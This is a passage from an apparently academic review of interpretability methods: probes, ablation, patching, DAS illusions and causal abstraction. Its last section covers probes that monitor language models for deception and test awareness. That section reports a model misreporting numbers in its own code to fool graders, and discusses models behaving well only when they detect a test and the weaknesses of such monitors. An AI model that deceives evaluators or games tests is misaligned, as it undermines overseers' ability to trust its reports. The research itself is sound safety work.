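| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
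| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and importance (a rank correlation of 0.085). But the number of removed directions varied widely, and removing 738 random directions was nearly as destructive as removing the 738 that carried grammatical relations. Counting only the damage beyond that of random removal gives a rank correlation of about 0.58 in the table. With six properties, neither correlation differs significantly from zero, so the experiment doesn't settle whether probe accuracy and importance are related in general.

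The phrase boundaries are a clearer result, because probes could decode them and yet BERT did slightly better without them in the main test, where it could see the word it was predicting. But when Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing the boundaries lowered its score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. In both tests, they removed the information only at the end of the network, and they suggest that an earlier stage may already have used it.

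### A network that counts

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of decodability and use. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer *vision transformer* to count between one and ten black shapes, until it made no errors on test images. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and computes a vector, called a token, for each patch. An extra token, called CLS, belongs to no patch, and the network computes its answer from CLS after the last layer. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens.

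In their basic experiment, one image contained shapes A and B, and a second image contained only A. They ran the network on both, then used activation patching to transplant tokens from one run into the same layer of the other:

| Transplanted token | Recipient image | Change in the answer | Layers where this worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape B | One shape | 1 to 2 | Early |
| Empty patches from B's position | Two shapes | 2 to 1 | Early |
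| Shape A, from the two-shape image | One shape | 1 to 2 | Middle |
| Shape A, from the one-shape image | Two shapes | 2 to 1 | Middle |
| CLS, from the two-shape image | One shape | 1 to 2 | Final |
| CLS, from the one-shape image | Two shapes | 2 to 1 | Final |

The first two results are unsurprising, since adding or removing a shape early on is like editing the image. The result of transplanting A is more surprising, because both images contain A in the same place. If A's token described only A, exchanging the two versions would change nothing. By the middle layers, the token must also contain information about the rest of the image.

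Huang and Chang then trained linear probes to read the exact count from a single token. Accuracy was low for every kind of token in the early layers. In the middle layers it rose above 90% for CLS. It rose more gradually for the shapes' tokens and passed 90% in the final layers. The probes and the transplants therefore gave conflicting results in three cases.

In the final layers, probes read the count accurately from the shapes' tokens, but transplanting those tokens does not change the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that attention has stopped moving information from them to CLS by then. After the last attention step, transplanting them cannot change the answer, because the network's design makes the answer depend on CLS alone.

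The count can also be read from the CLS token in the middle layers, and transplanting that token has no effect there either. This is probably because attention still updates CLS in later layers, and the shapes' tokens, which still come from the recipient image, can supply the original count again. The lack of effect therefore doesn't show that the network doesn't use the count already in CLS. One could test that by transplanting CLS and also blocking its attention to the other tokens.

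The shapes' tokens in the middle layers are the reverse case, since probes decode the count from them poorly but transplanting one changes the answer. Partial information could explain this. Suppose a token indicated only whether the image had one shape or more than one. If all ten counts were equally common, the best possible probe would be right on 20% of images: all those with one shape, and a ninth of the rest. Transplanting the token could still change the answer from 1 to 2. Results with more shapes fit this explanation. In one test, when Huang and Chang took a rectangle's token from an image with three shapes and put it into an image with only the rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

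Huang and Chang report the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images. They tested all the pairs on one network, trained on artificial shapes, and they call their account of how attention moves the count preliminary. Each token has 768 units, so the results don't identify the role of any single unit.

A property can also be decodable from so many layers that decoding doesn't show where the network uses it. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe was 100% accurate in all 32 layers of the model Chameleon-7B, but interventions had their largest effect in a single early layer.

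### Grammar and attention patterns

If language models rely on the sentence structure that probes find in them, we might expect models with more accurate probes to do better on grammar tests. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) checked this in 32 models in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*. Their probes reconstructed which words in a sentence depend on which others. The grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and a model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

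Across models, none of the three kinds of probe significantly predicted the overall score. Among individual areas of grammar, the only significant result was for words such as "himself", which must agree with what they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues distrust this result because a control probe that learned only the meanings of individual words also predicted one of the grammar scores.

They then looked at individual sentences from four difficult sets. For three of the sets, in most models, the probe's success at finding the crucial connection matched the model's success on the item only 40% to 60% of the time. Two unrelated outcomes would match 50% of the time if at least one succeeded half the time, so this is little or no agreement beyond chance.

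The study is strong evidence against predicting grammatical ability from probe scores. It is weaker evidence about whether the models use the structure that the probes find, because Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on any model. All 32 models might use that structure and differ in grammatical ability for other reasons.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, did intervene, on attention heads in three language models with about a billion active parameters. Xu selected heads by how strongly they attend to the words that matter for a task, which is a common way to guess a head's role, although it measures attention and not information. For example, one task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and some of the selected heads attended to "Mary". Xu then removed the five highest-scoring heads and compared the change in accuracy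 with the effect of removing random heads from the same layers. The outcomes varied widely, as these cases show:

| Task | Model | Selected heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a year later than the one stated | Pythia 1B | −69 points | 0 points |
| Name the recipient | OLMoE 1B-7B | −18 points | −0.5 points |
| Name the recipient | Pythia 1B | +7 points | +3 points |
| Continue a sequence, such as the days of the week | OLMo 1B | −81 points | −58 points |
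| Recall which city a person lives in | Pythia 1B | +37 points | −8 points |

In the sequence task, all five of OLMo's selected heads were in the first layer, where removing any five heads tends to be destructive. The random comparison therefore showed that the 81-point loss from removing them was not strong evidence for these particular heads. In the city task, removing the selected heads raised Pythia's accuracy from 49% to 86%. Most of these heads attended mainly to the first token and only secondarily to the cities, and their output seems to have interfered with the answer.

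The size of the effect also depended on how it was measured. When Xu removed the selected heads from OLMo in the year task, accuracy fell by less than one point, but the model's preference for correct years over incorrect ones shrank substantially.

Similarity to the brain also seems to be a poor guide to a head's importance. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared attention heads with recordings of people's brain activity while they completed sequences. The heads that most resembled the recordings were not the ones that mattered most to the model's performance. Similarly, activity in the monkeys' area LIP tracked their choices, but silencing the area had little lasting effect.

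### Features that do matter

Some features have large and specific effects. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, on four tasks whose answers depend on patterns in the prompt. In one task, the prompt gives a label for each pair of trigger words, such as "find" for "produce" and "smell". One of these pairs then appears among irrelevant words, and the model has to give its label.

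For each task, Hoang and colleagues selected features that were active just before the answer in at least 90% of examples, and across nearly all variants of the prompt. This left 4 to 78 features out of about 65,000. They tested only examples the model had answered correctly, so its accuracy before ablation was 100%. In the trigger-word task, removing nine features from one type of SAE reduced accuracy to 18.4%. Removing random sets of nine other features with similar frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6%, averaged over 20 sets.

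The selected features did more damage than the random ones in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type. The weakest case was a fall to 95.7%, compared with 98.3% for the random sets. The matching can only be approximate, because Hoang and colleagues had already selected every feature that met the activity threshold, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 75 points.

In this case, however, mutual information did not predict use. If a feature is active in every example of a task, whether it is on or off carries no information about which answer is correct. If it is active in 90% of examples, whether it is on or off can carry at most 0.469 bits. The feature's strength might still vary with the answer, but the selection didn't require this. A search for features with high mutual information with the answer could therefore have missed the ones that mattered most. Those features probably carry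 information about which kind of task the model is doing.

Hoang and colleagues also found that removing the same feature in different prompts rarely changed the output in a consistent direction, as one would expect of a feature that helps to copy or look up whatever the prompt supplies. A large drop in accuracy therefore shows that the task needs the features, but not which variable, if any, they represent.

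*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes features whose effects match a particular variable more closely. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an accountant", the model has to choose "an" before it writes the noun. They looked for features that were active at this point and connected with the coming noun. A feature counted as connected if it made the noun more likely, or if the noun appeared in at least half of the texts that activated the feature most.

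When a model had correctly chosen "an", setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. When it had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features' activity by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help. These changes had almost no effect on sentences where "a" was correct. Since "a" is much more common in English, the models probably choose it by default and need information about the noun only to override that default. An experiment that used only nouns taking "a" would have found that the features carry this information, but not that the models use it.

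Hanna and Ameisen argue that decoding a future word cannot show that a model planned it. A probe could predict the later numbers when a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6, even though continuing that series requires no planning.

### When information predicts use

These studies do not show how often networks in general use the information their units carry. The closest evidence is the experiment on BERT, where removing information did more harm than removing random directions for four of six decodable properties. That experiment covered only a few properties in one model, and it tested whole layers rather than individual units.

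The relation looks weaker for single units, partly because their importance is hard to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored neurons by how much removing them affected a language model's reasoning, separately on each half of the data. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.059. With agreement this low, no other score can be expected to correlate with either set at more than about √0.059, or 0.24, so a weak correlation between a neuron's information and the damage from removing it would be little evidence that the two are unrelated. For groups of 100 neurons, the agreement between the two halves rose to 0.781.

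Redundancy can also hide a unit's role, because other units may carry the same information. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), removing a single unit that distinguished grammatical words from content words hardly changed the model's predictions. The paper argues for removing the shared direction instead, which takes the information out of all the units at once. Later layers may also compensate for a missing unit.

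The answer depends at least as much on how the units are chosen as on how they are tested. Selecting units because they carry information gave mixed results, both in the image classifiers and in *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026), which examined a probe for truth. Hoang and colleagues had good results selecting units whose activity was consistent during a task. Hanna and Ameisen's criteria included a feature's influence on the output, so the features they selected were already more likely to affect it.

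Some researchers select units by ablation. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) ranked attention heads by how much more their removal damaged one type of task than others. Removing the top five heads was cleanly selective in 13 of 18 combinations of model and task, and not selective in three. This success rate doesn't measure how often information predicts use, because the ranking was already based on that damage.

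The truth unit from the earlier examples came from a search for high mutual information, so its 0.531 bits justify testing it but are only weak evidence that the model uses it. The test should measure answers that depend on whether a statement is true, especially where the model's default answer would be different. The model's average performance on ordinary text could stay the same even if the unit were essential for those answers.

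## Can use be measured, and do interventions settle a unit's function?

Some information measures are designed to quantify use directly. They either include the network's output or the animal's behaviour in the calculation, or they use interventions instead of observations.

### Information that also informs the choice

In *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proposed that a neural code should include only the features of activity that carry stimulus information the animal uses to make its choice. They call the amount of this information *intersection information*. Park and colleagues later applied this measure to confirmation bias.

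A unit can carry information about both the stimulus and the behaviour even if its information about the stimulus has no effect on the behaviour. Suppose an animal sees a shape that is red or green and moves left or right. The animal turns in the direction of the motion, quickly if it is alert and slowly if it is not. Colour, direction and alertness are independent, and each has two equally likely values. A unit has four levels of activity, one for each combination of colour and alertness. It carries 1 bit about the stimulus (the colour) and 1 bit about the behaviour (the speed), and the behaviour carries 1 bit about the stimulus (the direction). But the behaviour doesn't depend on the colour, which is all the unit carries about the shape.

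Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant for behavior*, gave a definition that handles this case. With S for the stimulus, R for the unit's response and C for the choice:

II(S;R;C) = min{SI(C:{S;R}), SI(S:{R;C})}

SI is the redundant part in a partial information decomposition. The first term is the information about the choice that the stimulus and the response each provide, and the second is the information about the stimulus that the response and the choice each provide. Both terms are zero for the unit that signals colour and alertness.

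The first term alone is sometimes too high. Suppose a light is on half the time, a hunger unit is independently active half the time, and an animal presses a lever only when the light is on and the unit is active. The light and the unit each carry 0.311 bits about the pressing, and the decomposition that Pica and colleagues use counts all of it as shared, although the unit carries no information about the light. The second term is zero here, so the minimum of the two is correctly zero.

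Intersection information cannot exceed I(S;R), I(R;C) or I(S;C). Suppose the model answers "true" exactly when the truth unit is active. Then R and C are the same, both terms equal I(S;R), and the intersection information is 0.531 bits. It would be zero if the answers were unrelated to the unit.

Pica and colleagues applied the measure to 299 neurons in rats telling textures apart with their whiskers. Spike timing carried about as much information about the texture (0.009 bits) as spike count did (0.0085 bits). But the intersection information was 0.007 bits for timing and 0.003 bits for count, which suggests that the rats relied more on timing. Panzeri, Engel and Celotto (2026), in *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code*, use the same idea to distinguish the precision at which spike times carry information from the possibly coarser precision at which that information informs behaviour.

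The analysis depended on the rats' mistakes, which they made on about 23% of trials. If a network makes no mistakes, S and C are the same variable, and every unit's intersection information equals its ordinary information about the label. The measure would have added nothing for the vision transformer that counted shapes without errors. Anyone who uses it on a language model needs questions the model sometimes gets wrong.

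A more basic limitation is that the measure is still observational. Suppose a second unit copies the truth unit, but the copy has no effect on the answer. The two units have the same joint probabilities with the truth and the answer, so the copy also scores 0.531 bits. Pica and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish a unit that transmits the information from one that only correlates with it. A score of zero is more informative, because it is evidence that the unit, at least by itself, did not contribute to performance on that task.

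In an experiment that Panzeri and colleagues discuss, O'Connor and colleagues intervened on neurons in mice to test whether the animals use the information those neurons carry. The mice used their whiskers to detect a pole, and both the rate and the timing of spikes carried information about its location and the mice's choices. The experimenters then used light to activate the neurons when no pole was within reach. Imposing an informative spike rate made the mice report a pole, but adding information in the timing did not make them report it more often. So timing seemed to add nothing in this task, although it may well matter for textures. The light also activated many neurons at once, so it could not have reproduced a code that depends on timing differences between neighbouring neurons.

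### Measuring the effect of imposed values

Information theory can also describe the results of interventions. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, defined the *information flow* from X to Y as the mutual information between the values someone imposes on X and the values that Y then takes:

I(X→Y) = H(Y*) − Σₓ p(x) H(Y|do(x))

Here do(x) means forcing X to the value x, and Y* is Y when the researcher sets X at random with probabilities p(x). If the researcher only observed X, the same formula would give ordinary mutual information.

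In their example, a unit W is on or off with equal probability, and units X and Y each copy it. X and Y always agree, so their mutual information is 1 bit. But if a researcher forces X on or off, Y still copies W and is on half the time. Both H(Y*) and H(Y|do(x)) are 1 bit, so the information flow from X to Y is 0.

Information can also flow from one unit to another when their mutual information is zero. Let a fourth unit Z be the exclusive-or of X and Y. Since X and Y always agree, Z is always off and has no mutual information with anything. But if the researcher holds Y fixed, Z changes whenever W does, and the flow from W to Z is 1 bit.

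Mutual information has other causal counterparts. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) studies one that replaces H(Y*) with the ordinary entropy of Y, and so measures how much intervening on X reduces the uncertainty about Y. This measure can disagree with information flow. In the network above, forcing X makes Z random, because Y still copies W. The flow from X to Z is 0, since Z is equally random whichever value X has. The alternative gives −1 bit, because Z was constant before the intervention and is random after it. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) points out that information flow lacks the chain rule by which ordinary information from several sources adds up, and proposes a measure that has it.

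Philosophers of biology reached a similar quantity by asking whether genes determine their products more finely than other factors in the cell do. In *Measuring Causal Specificity*, Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015) used information theory to measure how *specific* a cause is to its effect. A radio dial that selects among many stations is much more specific than a switch that only turns the radio on. They show that the measure is well defined only once someone chooses a probability distribution over the states of the cause.

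The measured information flow can depend heavily on how often the researcher imposes each of the unit's states. Suppose a unit fully determines whether a model issues a warning, and is active on one input in 10,000. If the researcher imposes its two states as often as they naturally occur, the information flow is 0.00147 bits. If the researcher imposes them equally often, it is 1 bit. The first figure measures how much of the ordinary variation in warnings is due to the unit, and the second measures how well someone could control warnings through it. Griffiths and colleagues found several difficulties in using such a measure to single out genes, and Weber (2017) replied in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?* that these can be met. Weber had earlier defended restricting the comparison to biologically normal interventions. For network units, reporting both figures takes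 little extra work, since the same experiment provides both.

Information flow also doesn't show which variable the unit represents. A unit unrelated to truth that pushes the model towards answering "true" has a high information flow to the answer. Panzeri and colleagues therefore propose an interventional form of intersection information. The researcher first learns from recordings which stimulus each pattern of activity indicates, then imposes patterns and counts how often the choice matches the indicated stimulus. They recommend weighting each pattern by how often it occurs naturally, because an artificial pattern may strongly affect behaviour but rarely occur without intervention. The recordings are necessary because intervention alone can't show what the activity normally indicates.

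### When removing a unit changes little

Ablation can understate what a unit contributes, because other components may compensate for its absence. Suppose the truth unit adds 2 to a model's score for the answer "true". When a researcher removes the unit, a later component that is normally inactive adds 1.5, so the score drops by only 0.5.

Researchers have observed this in language models and call it self-repair or the "hydra effect". Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that later components compensate only partly for an ablated attention head, and by different amounts on different inputs. An average over many inputs may therefore include some where compensation hides nearly all of the ablation's effect and others where it hides very little.

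A researcher can separate the two parts by repeating the ablation while holding the later components at their original activity. In the example, this gives a drop of 2, which is what the unit contributed to the intact network. The drop of 0.5 from the first ablation measures how much the network's answer depends on having the unit. Researchers who claim a unit is unimportant should state which of these they measured.

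*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a case of *overdetermination*, in which each of several pathways is enough to produce the same behaviour. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because there may be no single answer to which pathway is responsible. It recommends more targeted interventions, such as removing pathways in combination.

### Imposed states that never occur

Setting a unit to zero may put it far outside its normal range. If a unit's activity always lies between 4 and 6, the following layers have never received a zero from it, so their response may be weak evidence of what the unit does. Patching in the unit's value from another real input keeps the unit within its normal range, but that value may still never occur together with the rest of the network's activity.

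Ay and Polani describe two circuits that show why this matters. In both, units X and Y copy the same earlier unit, so they always agree. In the first circuit, the output Z copies X. In the second, Z copies X when X and Y agree, and is set by a coin toss when they disagree. The circuits behave identically until someone intervenes. If a researcher sets both X and Y, the information flow from X to Z is 1 bit in the first circuit and 0.31 bits in the second.

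The intervention has revealed a real difference between the circuits, but only in states that neither circuit enters by itself. It is therefore unclear how much the difference should count in an account of what X does in ordinary operation. A researcher can at least check whether the patched activity resembles activity on real inputs, and whether the result also holds for the patches that resemble it most.

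### A part that does more than the whole

When a variable is spread over many units, researchers often patch only one direction in a layer's activity. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which uses gradient descent to adjust the direction until patching it changes the output as it would if the network implemented a hypothesised algorithm.

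Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can succeed with a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 2 for true statements and 0 for false ones, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. The second is 0 for both, but if it were active, the model would lean towards "true" in proportion to the unit's activity. The layer's activity is then (2, 0) for a true statement and (0, 0) for a false one.

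Now patch the direction d = (1, 1)/√2 from the true statement into the false one. The true statement's activity along d is 2/√2 = √2, and the false statement's is 0, so the patched activity is

(0, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1)

The second unit has gone from 0 to 1, and the model's output shifts towards "true". This unit, which Makelov and colleagues call *dormant*, affects the output but doesn't track truth. The first unit tracks truth but has no effect. The direction combines the two, so it looks as if it encodes truth when it doesn't.

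They found a real case in a language model that had to complete sentences with the right name, as in the example with Mary and John. DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode a name's position, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction for the same information in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and the evidence supported this one when they traced its role through the model by other means. Patching directions can therefore be useful, but it needs such additional evidence.

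The interpretation is disputed. Makelov and colleagues consider another reading, in which both directions in the MLP layer represent the variable and normally cancel each other out, but they find it implausible because it would require such a pair in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components. In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because some intuitively good explanations also meet it. They also argued that the cases found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

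Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, make the problem easier to detect. They use the effect of copying a layer's whole state as a reference, because that copy involves no training and so shows what the network itself produces. In the example, copying the whole state gives (2, 0), which doesn't change the answer. Patching d changes the answer by 1, while patching the remaining direction, (1, −1)/√2, gives (1, −1) and changes it by −1. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. The effect of one part can therefore exceed the effect of the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect.

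This is common in published results. On one benchmark, directions found by DAS typically had two to three times the effect of copying the whole state. In a small model that judged film reviews, copying a single learned direction in the last state before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state. Much of the excess comes from rewarding the method for ever larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that the method aimed to match the effect of copying the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

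A single unit chosen in advance avoids this problem because nobody optimised it. A researcher who searches thousands of units for the one with the largest effect is selecting for that effect, and should compare it with the effect of the whole layer. This comparison is limited because copying the state at only one position can have little effect, as with the vision transformer's CLS token.

### When any algorithm fits

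In methods based on *causal abstraction*, a researcher writes a simple algorithm, matches its variables to parts of the network's activity, and swaps values between inputs. If the network's outputs change as the algorithm's do, this counts as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

The matching needs a map from activity to variables, and its result depends on which maps are allowed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network if the map is unrestricted. One condition is that different inputs produce different activity in every layer, so the map can in effect identify the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. In the paper's experiments, learned maps achieved nearly perfect scores even on networks with random weights. The maps also worked on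 new test data, so holding out data would not have exposed the problem.

This is the problem of choosing a decoder again, and intervening doesn't remove it. Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting the map to linear functions if there is reason to think the network represents the variable linearly, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model realising a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do so. That is some support for linear maps, but most searches have looked for linear representations and would tend to miss non-linear ones.

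A claim about one unit with a fixed threshold is much less exposed to this objection because there is hardly any map to learn.

### Causal relevance and causal role

Even a clean intervention may not settle a unit's function. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's *causal relevance*, meaning that changing it changes the behaviour, from its *causal role*, the operation it performs.

The main example comes from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a certain region of the bird's brain immediately disrupts its song, but permanently destroying the region disrupts the song only temporarily. The recovery suggests that the rest of the brain can produce the song without the region, and that suddenly silencing the region disturbs the circuits that receive its signals. The silencing experiment alone would suggest that the region produces part of the song.

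Jeurissen and colleagues interpreted a similar recovery in monkeys as a sign that other neurons had taken over the silenced area's role in the task. The finch results suggest another possibility, that the area never had that role and the other neurons only had to adjust to losing its input. An early deficit followed by recovery fits both explanations, but recovery without any practice at the task would favour the second.

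An artificial network with fixed weights doesn't recover from losing a unit, but a researcher can imitate recovery by briefly retraining the rest of the network. If removing the truth unit makes the model worse at judging statements, and retraining on text unrelated to such judgements restores its performance, then later layers probably depended more on the unit's usual level of input than on its information about truth. If only retraining on judging statements helps, the unit more likely supplied something that the model had to relearn.

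### Is a circuit specific to its task?

A component may also be relevant to one task only because it is relevant to all tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this for *circuits*, sets of components that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. They studied six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five language models. For each example, they selected the 10% of components with the largest estimated effect on the answer. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its examples.

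They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the components, and once with single neurons. They also used two methods of estimating the effects, and both results appear here:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% and 78.4% | 3.9% and 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

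Circuits of heads and blocks were consistent from one example to the next. Removing a task's circuit generally did more damage than removing random components of the same kinds, so the circuits would pass the usual test of importance. But removing a different task's circuit did almost as much damage. In one model, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks that probably do general work for every task.

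Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred across examples. In a smaller test on one model, circuits made of SAE features behaved much like neuron circuits. Li and Subramani point out that sharing components between tasks may be a strength of these models rather than a failure of the method. Even so, a drop in accuracy on one task after an ablation supports a claim about that task only if accuracy on other tasks drops less.

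Which components were included in a circuit also depended heavily on the method used to find it. Two methods applied to the same task produced circuits of heads and blocks that shared on average only 23% of their combined components, while one of the methods produced circuits for two different tasks that shared 56%.

Even a neuron that matters only for addition might represent one of the numbers being added, the sum, or the presence of a plus sign in the prompt.

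### Tests that separate rival accounts

Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component is supposed to perform, then looking for interventions for which rival accounts predict different results. They describe a 2016 experiment by Li and colleagues on mice that had to remember, through a delay, which movement to make. During the delay, neural activity in both halves of the brain predicted the coming movement. Each half might have sustained this activity alone, both might have held the same information, or each might have needed the other.

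Silencing one half disturbed its activity, but the activity returned to its course soon after the silencing ended. When the experimenters silenced both halves, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay. Together, the two experiments show that either half could maintain the plan and that an intact half could restore the other.

The truth unit allows similar comparisons. Suppose that the model judges whether statements are true, and that a researcher patches the unit's activity into a false, hesitantly worded statement. The activity comes either from a true statement in the same hesitant style, or from another false statement in a confident style. In a third test, the researcher sets the unit to zero. Five accounts of the unit make these predictions:

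| Account of the unit | Patch from a true, hesitant statement | Patch from a false, confident statement | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents truth, and later layers read it | Answer moves towards "true" | No change | Judgements of truth get worse |
| Represents confident style, which the model treats as a sign of truth | No change | Answer moves towards "true" | Judgements that rely on style change |
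| Supplies a steady input to later layers | No change | No change | Many unrelated tasks get worse |
| Receives a copy of truth that nothing reads | No change | No change | No change |
| Represents truth, but other units carry it too | Little change | No change | Little change |

The last two accounts are hard to distinguish by patching one unit at a time. The researcher can patch all the other units that carry information about truth, then repeat the patch with this unit included. If later layers use the unit, including it should shift the model's scores further toward the other answer. The researcher should measure the score for each answer because patching the other units may already have flipped the answer.

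A unit could also pass the tests in the first row if it only promoted the word "true", acting close to the output with no role in working out the answer. To check this, the researcher can give the model a false statement, ask whether it is *false*, and have it reply "true" or "false". The correct reply is now "true". Setting the unit to its usual level for true statements should push the model towards "false" if the unit represents the truth of the statement, and towards "true" if it only promotes the word.

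## What should support a claim that a feature represents deception or test awareness?

People who assess AI models for safety are especially interested in two internal states. In *deception*, a model tries to make someone believe something false. In *test awareness* (also called evaluation awareness), it distinguishes tests from ordinary use. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Researchers make four kinds of claim about the probes and features that track these states:

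| Claim | Purpose | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The feature detects the state | Monitoring a model | Accurate predictions on new data, at the rate at which the state really occurs |
| The feature explains a behaviour | Understanding why a model acted as it did | The model uses the information |
| The feature controls a behaviour | Steering a model | Changing the feature changes this behaviour and little else |
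| The state is absent | Ruling out a danger | The method would have found the state if it had been there |

A monitor can rely on a copy of a signal even if nothing later in the network uses that copy, because the monitor's accuracy doesn't depend on what the model does with the signal. The other claims need more evidence.

### What a monitor has to predict

Much current work on deception probes builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. They trained linear probes on the activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with simple material, such as responses to instructions to be honest or dishonest, and tested them on more realistic cases, such as concealing insider trading. The *AUROC*, which is the probability that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one, was between 0.96 and 0.999. When the threshold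 was set so that 1% of ordinary chat responses exceeded it, the probe detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

These are strong results, but deception is presumably much rarer in ordinary use, so most alarms could be false there, as with the rare-event detector. If one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of those and gives a false alarm on 1% of the rest will raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones in a million conversations. In general, if the state occurs with probability π, the detection rate is t and the false-alarm rate is f:

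share of alarms that are correct = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

When π is this small, lowering f helps much more than raising t. A stricter threshold might catch only half of the deceptive conversations but give a false alarm on only one honest conversation in 10,000. The probe would then raise about 150 alarms, a third of them correct. If a probe raises no false alarms in n honest conversations, the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that f is below about 3/n. Showing that f is no more than one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 honest conversations without a false alarm.

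The new data should also differ from the training data in the ways that real use does. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on a small model's lies about one subject (geography, science or history) scored an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two. But the lies followed the same template in all three subjects, and the paper warns that the probes may have learned the template. A stricter test would train probes on one form of deception and evaluate them on another, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did.

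### Which responses are lies?

Accuracy figures depend on labels, but it is often unclear whether a model was being deceptive. Researchers can instruct a model to lie, but it may not comply. When Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to respond deceptively to factual statements, 40% of its answers were still correct. Labelling the answers by the instruction would wrongly count these as lies. A false answer also doesn't deceive anyone if the user asked for it.

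Spontaneous deception is more relevant to safety, but it can be hard to recognise. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2 explained its solutions to programming tasks so convincingly that the graders who had marked it as cheating seemed to be wrong. On closer inspection, the model had misreported numbers in its own code. Its explanations could be checked against the code, but no such record exists for what a model believes or intends.

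Fiction is another difficult case, because a character's false statement isn't a lie by the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's report on its tests of the model, has a section on "internal conflation of roleplay with deception". If a feature is active during both roleplay and deception, whether its activation on roleplay counts as an error depends on how the researcher labels fiction.

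Wrong labels also limit what a test can show. If 1% of the supposedly honest responses are lies that nobody noticed, a perfect probe will appear to have a false-alarm rate of 1%. Such a test cannot show that a probe is accurate enough to detect a state that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

### Probes that follow the format

A probe for test awareness can easily learn what tests look like. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate benchmark questions from users' requests to a chatbot. A language model then rewrote some of the requests as benchmark questions, for instance by adding four answer options. Devbunova also trained a second probe on pairs of datasets, so that both tests and ordinary use included structured and casual prompts. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as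 a test:

| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual prompts from a test dataset | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

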